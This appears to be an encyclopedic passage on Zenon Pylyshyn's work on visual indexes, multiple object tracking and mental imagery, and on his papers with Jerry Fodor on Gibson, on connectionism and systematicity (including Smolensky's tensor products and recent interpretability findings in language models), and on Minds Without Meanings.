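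That answer works well when attention picks out one place rather than another. It is weaker when the same line has both kinds of arrowhead and people see a different length depending on which kind they attend to, because attention then seems to affect how the visual system weighs the parts of a single figure. Many nerve connections also run back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Pylyshyn could assign every apparent effect of belief to a stage before or after early vision, but his claim risks being true by definition unless there is an independent way to mark where early vision starts and stops.

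### Visual indexes

Even if early vision works without help from thought, thought still needs a way to pick out particular things in the scene. Suppose two identical sparrows are on a wire and you think one is about to fly off. The description "small brown bird" fits both, and "the one on the left" picks out the wrong bird if they change places.

Pylyshyn's answer was the visual index. He also called these pointers FINSTs, short for "fingers of instantiation". If you keep a finger on a moving object, you can find it again without knowing what it is. An index works in roughly this way:

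1. Something in the scene, such as an object that suddenly appears, attracts an index automatically.
2. The index stays with the object as it moves, even if its color or shape changes.
3. Thought can use the index to ask about that object, for example whether it is red or lies to the left of another one.
4. The mind can then attach the answers to the right object.

A flash or movement can attract an index to an object, but the index records neither that event nor the object's location. If it recorded the location, it would lose the object as soon as the object moved. Pylyshyn compared indexes to the words "this" and "that", which can pick something out without describing it.

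In *Some Primitive Mechanisms of Spatial Attention*, Pylyshyn described his method as looking for very simple mechanisms that he had good reason to think must exist, and then confirming them by experiment. He thought there were only four or five indexes because they were part of the mind's functional architecture, which has limited resources. The number came from experiments, and the theory does not explain why it is not, for example, ten. As further support, he pointed out that people can tell at a glance how many dots there are, up to about four, but usually have to count larger numbers.

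### Following several objects at once

Most researchers in the 1980s thought of attention as a single spotlight that moves from place to place. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, tested whether people could follow more things than one spotlight would allow. People saw ten objects on a screen, and up to five flashed to show that they were targets. Then all ten moved at random. Because the objects looked identical, people could tell which were targets only by keeping track of them. When one object changed, people had to say whether it was a target.

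With a single spotlight of attention, a viewer would have to visit the targets in turn. On each visit, the viewer would return to the target's remembered position, take the nearest object to be the target, and update the remembered position. If there are four targets and each visit takes a tenth of a second, every target goes unwatched for about 0.4 seconds. A target moving at 5 cm per second travels 2 cm in that time. If another object is then closer to the remembered position, the viewer mistakes it for the target and keeps following it.

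Pylyshyn and Storm chose speeds and distances at which this method would be right no more than about 40 percent of the time, even on assumptions that favored it. People were right 87 percent of the time. This is strong evidence against a spotlight as slow as the one they assumed and fits the idea that people follow several objects in parallel.

The idea of a fixed number of indexes has held up less well. In *How many objects can you track*, Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) varied the objects' speed and found that people could follow up to eight slow objects, but only one at very high speeds. The number also depended on the spacing between objects. They concluded that tracking draws on a flexible resource that people can divide among more or fewer objects. A later theory sets no limit on the number of trackers and attributes mistakes to crowding, in which the brain circuits that follow one object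 also suppress signals from nearby ones.

Pylyshyn's theory can explain the results for fast objects, which pass close to one another more often, so an index may jump to the wrong object. It is harder to explain how people track eight slow objects with four or five indexes, although slow movement also gives a moving spotlight of attention time to help. The figure of four or five therefore now looks like a typical result under certain conditions, and probably not a fixed feature of the mind. The basic finding that people can track several identical moving objects has held up well, and his task is now a standard way to study attention. The speed and spacing results also don't refute his claim that vision can pick out a thing without describing it.

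### How indexes make images seem spatial

Pylyshyn used indexes to explain some imagery results that had first seemed to need an inner picture. If you imagine the island map on the wall in front of you, you can think of the church as being at a speck on the wall and the beach as being at a corner. An index connects each imagined place to something you can see. When you scan from the church to the beach, your attention crosses a real distance on the wall, and a larger distance takes longer.

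You can also answer questions about the image by looking at the wall. If you connect three imagined places to three specks in a row, you can see which place is in the middle. The brain does not need a space of its own for this, because it can use the space in the room.

Pylyshyn and Jonathan Cohen tested a related idea in 1999. People watched a small square disappear behind a surface and imagined it continuing to move in the dark. When it briefly reappeared, they had to say whether it was earlier or later than they had imagined. Their judgments were more accurate when they could see marks along its path. Pylyshyn concluded that people estimate when the square would reach each mark and think "now it is here", rather than moving a square through an inner space.

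Kosslyn complained that it was unclear what this indexing was. The explanation is also less persuasive when people imagine with their eyes closed. Pylyshyn suggested that they might then use a brief memory of the scene, or sounds and the felt position of their own body, but this is less specific than his explanation involving the wall.

He brought the two subjects together in *Seeing and Visualizing: It's Not What You Think* (2003). In the first four chapters, he discusses early vision and attention, and argues that even ordinary seeing does not produce a picture in the head. The fifth chapter is about indexes, and the last three are about imagery and visual thinking. Metapsychology's review of the book questioned whether he did justice to the experience of visualizing.

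*Things and Places* (2007) is more about how thoughts connect to objects. A mind that could pick things out only by description would need concepts for the description, and those concepts would have to connect to the world too. Pylyshyn argued that indexes stop this regress, because an object can attract an index before the person has any concept of what the object is.

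## The work with Jerry Fodor

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher who taught at MIT and later at Rutgers. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that the mind builds thoughts by combining reusable symbols according to rules, much as speakers build sentences. He and Pylyshyn published three major works together, in 1981, 1988 and 2015.

### Against seeing without inference

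The psychologist James Gibson, who died in 1979, thought his colleagues had made seeing too complicated. On the usual view, the light reaching the eyes doesn't carry enough information to settle what is there, so the mind has to work it out using memory and inference. Gibson held that the light does carry enough. Some properties of the light stay constant as people move around, and he thought people simply "pick up" these invariants. If he was right, a theory of vision does not need mental representations.

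In *How direct is visual perception?* (1981), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that Gibson's theory of direct perception is empty unless it limits which properties people can pick up. Without limits, a follower of Gibson could say that people recognize a shoe by picking up the property of being a shoe. The follower could also say that the art historian Bernard Berenson, who could tell a genuine Leonardo by looking, picked up the property of being by Leonardo. Answers like these are available for anything people can recognize, so they explain nothing.

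The obvious limit on what people can perceive directly is that eyes respond only to properties of light. People would then have to infer everything else they see, including that something is a shoe, which is the view Gibson rejected. A single glimpse is also usually compatible with more than one scene, yet people see a definite one. Fodor and Pylyshyn still thought much of what Gibson said was "both true and important", as long as it added to the usual theory rather than replacing it.

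Turvey, Shaw and two other supporters of Gibson answered that laws of nature connect things in the environment to patterns in the light. When you walk forward, for example, the pattern of light flows outward from the point you are heading toward. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that direct perception would be possible wherever such laws exist, so the dispute is largely about how many of these laws there are. Gibson's theory is most plausible for movement, edges and surfaces. It is hard to imagine a law that connects a pattern of light to whether something is a shoe, let alone to whether a painting is by Leonardo.

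### The case against neural networks

Unlike Gibson, connectionists accepted that the mind uses representations, but they doubted that these have to be structured symbols. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that nobody could explain a basic fact about thinking without structured symbols. Pylyshyn did some of the work on a fellowship from CIFAR, which had also given one to Hinton.

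Suppose a machine has to infer A from "A and B". A symbol system can have a rule that copies out the first part. The rule works for any two statements, however long, because the symbol for "A" is part of the symbol for "A and B". A network could instead have one unit for "A and B" that switches on another unit for "A". These units look related only because of their labels, and swapping the labels would not change what the network does.

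The main argument has three premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
3. A connectionist network either lacks such parts, and so leaves systematicity unexplained, or has them, and is then just one way to build a symbol system.

If all three are true, networks are not a new theory of the mind, and they would not be what Pylyshyn called its functional architecture. They may still show how the brain physically carries out the mind's symbolic processes. He and Fodor had no objection to networks as theories of this "implementation".

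### Is thought systematic?

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked readers to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. You could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then a native speaker who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other.

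An older argument relied on the claim that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland rejected that claim, noting that "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" is hard to follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow other sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as those in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But they did not want their case to depend on this dispute, and the point about John and Mary does not require anyone to understand infinitely many sentences.

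The philosopher Brian McLaughlin defends the claim that thought is systematic in *Systematicity redux* (2009), where he notes that some critics deny it and others say they don't understand it. If two thoughts count as structural relatives because they have the same parts, the premise assumes what the argument is meant to prove. Identifying the relatives by what they are about avoids this circularity. John's loving Mary and Mary's loving John involve the same people and the same relation, and you can say so without knowing how the brain represents either one.

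Idioms are an exception, since knowing the words "kick" and "bucket" does not tell you that kicking the bucket means dying. Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that nobody knew exactly how systematic natural languages are. They also called the systematicity of animal thought an empirical question, but they were "prepared to bet" that an animal that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger. Their argument requires only that many human thoughts be related in this way, and simple thoughts about who did what to whom clearly are.

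### Do shared parts explain it?

If the mind forms the thought that John loves Mary by putting names into two slots around "loves", it can form the reverse thought by switching the names. This is a good explanation, but symbols alone are not enough. A programmer could write a system with reusable symbols that accepts John only as the one who loves and Mary only as the one who is loved, and it would be unable to represent the thought that Mary loves John. So systematicity follows from symbols together with the right rules, and a full theory has to explain why minds have those rules.

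Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that connectionists could choose to build only networks that can represent both of two related thoughts or neither. But they said connectionists would also have to explain how nature produces only minds like that. Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, argued that the two sides are in the same position, because if symbol systems are in some sense systematic by natural law, some networks are too.

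The second premise therefore works better as a comparison than as a proof. A symbol system needs an odd extra rule to keep John out of the second slot, while a network with a separate unit for each thought needs something extra to ensure that if it can have one of the two thoughts, it can also have the other.

### Can a network have parts?

Suppose a network has three units, one each for John, loves and Mary. All three switch on for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so the network represents the two thoughts identically.

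As a solution, Hinton had suggested separate units for John as the one who loves and John as the one who is loved. But Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that these units would be no more related to each other than to any other unit, so a network could easily have one without the other. Longer thoughts would still cause confusion. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would switch on units for loving and hating, for John and Bill as the ones who love or hate, and for Mary and Sally as the ones who are loved or hated. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would switch on exactly the same units.

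Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had not given up on structure and that many had tried to build it into their networks. The best-known attempt is by Paul Smolensky, then at the University of Colorado. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he represented names and roles as vectors, or lists of numbers, and bound them together by multiplying the vectors.

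Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1). Let the agent, the one who loves, be (1, 0), and the patient, the one who is loved, be (0, 1). To bind a name to a role, you multiply each number in the name by each number in the role. This gives a 2-by-2 matrix, with a row for each number in the name and a column for each number in the role. You then add the two matrices for the thought. In this table, a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix:

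| Thought | Agent | Patient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | John: [1 0; 0 0] | Mary: [0 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] |
| Mary loves John | Mary: [0 0; 1 0] | John: [0 1; 0 0] | [0 1; 1 0] |

The sums are different, so the network can distinguish the two thoughts. It can also recover who loves whom. Multiplying the first sum by the agent vector gives (1, 0), the vector for John, and multiplying the second gives (0, 1), the vector for Mary. The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in both thoughts.

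With numbers this simple, each cell stands for one combination, such as John as agent. This looks a lot like Hinton's solution, but a single rule produces every combination from the same four vectors. If John is instead (0.6, 0.8) and the other vectors are similarly mixed, each number in the sum can depend on both John and Mary, and no part of the matrix stands for John alone.

Fodor and McLaughlin thought that representing a thought as a sum of vectors had a fatal flaw. In their reply, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (first published in 1990, reprinted in 1991), they held that a genuine part must be present whenever the whole is. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John", but a network that holds the sum does not also hold the vector for John. They argued that an absent vector cannot cause anything, so the network's operations cannot respond to the structure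 of the thought.

This reply is not convincing. One multiplication is enough to recover John from the sum, so the way the network combined the vectors can affect what it does next. The philosopher David Chalmers also reported in 1990 that he had trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones without first taking them apart. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), complained that Fodor and McLaughlin gave hardly any argument for their claim that parts must be explicitly present to have effects.

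But Aydede did not think this made Smolensky's theory a rival to the language of thought. The 1988 paper defined such a language by two features: its symbols combine by rules, and mental processes respond to how they are combined. How the brain stores the parts does not matter. If tensor products have both features, they are a new kind of language of thought. Eric Lormand, in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, also held that the 1988 argument fails but that its conclusion survives the proposed counterexamples.

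Smolensky denied that his networks merely implement a symbol system. Guarini defended him in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (1996), written at Pylyshyn's old university. The dispute depends partly on how classical symbols are defined. Tensor products fail Fodor and McLaughlin's strict test for classical symbols, which makes them a possible rival to the language of thought. Under the looser 1988 definition, they can count as a success for it.

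### What researchers have found in trained networks

Smolensky designed tensor products by hand. Researchers can now look for similar structure in networks that learned from data.

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), Assouel, Campbell and Webb studied a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text. They showed it four colored shapes and asked for the color of one. The model seemed to find the object's position first and then use it to look up the object's features. To test this, they swapped the model's internal codes for two positions without changing the image. In the layers that look up features, the swap was 93 to 99 percent effective at making the model name the other object's color. The same swap in earlier layers had much less effect.

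These position codes resemble Pylyshyn's visual indexes because they let the model refer to an object separately from its color and shape. Unlike visual indexes, they record where the object is.

Reusable parts can also cause mistakes. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested searches such as looking for a green T among green Ls and red Ts. The model they analyzed represented color and shape as reusable features, and it also attended to objects that shared one of these features with the target. A model with an unrelated code for every combination would be less likely to confuse them, so the errors are evidence of shared parts. The errors disappeared when the researchers trained models to point to objects one at a time by writing their coordinates.

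McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky himself, carried out the most direct test of Smolensky's idea in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They asked whether ordinary language models learn something like tensor products without being designed to, and found that a tensor-product formula could closely approximate the internal vectors in seven models.

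They then edited the vectors of one model, GPT-OSS, while it was working. For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the code for 3 in its position with the code for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked about 98 percent of the time. They could also move "clever" in "The spy helped the clever poet", so that the model responded as if the spy were the clever one. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90 percent.

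Another of their tests addresses the objection to Hinton's solution. If a model stores "scientist as subject" as a single item, unrelated to "scientist as object", then a formula that the researchers fitted without any examples of "scientist" as a subject should fail when the word appears in that role. For almost all the models they tested, the formula handled new combinations like this much better than chance, which suggests that the models do combine words with roles.

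### Does this refute the 1988 argument?

These results support the first half of the argument more than they weaken it. Fodor and Pylyshyn always accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, and their 1988 paper argued that a successful network would need symbol-like structure. Finding such structure in successful networks counts against the view that they succeed without it.

But it is less clear that the networks merely implement a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues think they are only approximately symbolic, partly because one edit in ten fails. That is weak evidence, since the edits would also fail if the formula were slightly wrong. Better evidence comes from a decoder they trained to reconstruct sentences from a language model's own vectors. It was right 71 percent of the time with vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96 percent of the time with the formula's versions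 of those vectors, even though it had never trained on the formula's versions. The model seems to contain a rougher version of the structure that the formula describes exactly. If the roughness helps it handle the less rule-governed parts of language, a purely symbolic theory would leave out something important.

How GPT-OSS got its symbol-like structure is a bigger problem for the 1988 paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn described networks as machines for drawing statistical inferences, and doubted that much of thinking is statistical inference. GPT-OSS developed the structure through training, without anyone programming symbols into it, and training may be the kind of mechanism they said connectionists lacked.

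But training does not yet explain why people think systematically. Language models are trained on text written by people who already think that way, and on far more language than any child hears. McCoy and colleagues say that their results alone do not justify strong claims about the brain, and that researchers would have to look for tensor products in brain recordings. Fodor and Pylyshyn were probably right that systematic thinking needs parts that can be recombined, but they were too pessimistic about whether networks could learn them.

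### Minds Without Meanings

Even if thoughts have parts, something has to make those parts refer to John, Mary or anything else. Fodor and Pylyshyn's last joint work, *Minds Without Meanings* (2015), is about what does this. Many philosophers hold that a concept has a meaning in addition to the thing it refers to. The classic reason comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege. The morning star and the evening star are both Venus, but someone can believe that the morning star is a planet without believing that the evening star is. So the two concepts seem to differ in meaning.

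Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that concepts refer to things and have no further meaning. In Frege's example, a person doesn't realize that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. On their view, this person has two mental representations of Venus that differ in form. Mental processes respond to form, so the person can reason with one representation without connecting it to the other. Decades earlier, Pylyshyn had used the same idea that mental processes respond to form to explain how a physical system could think.

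The book argues that cause and effect, rather than meanings, connect concepts to things. For things in view, visual indexes make the connection without a description or an inference. On this point the book is closer to Gibson than the 1981 paper was, although a viewer cannot learn what an object is from its index.

Fodor probably had indexes in mind when he wrote in 2009 that Pylyshyn's recent work might get cognitive science out of its "pickle".

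The theory is much less developed for things that nobody can see. People can think about Julius Caesar, but no index can reach him. A causal chain may run from Caesar through historians and their books to someone reading about him today, so the theory has to explain why the reader is thinking about Caesar and not about one of the books. Thoughts about numbers are even harder to explain, because numbers don't seem to cause anything.
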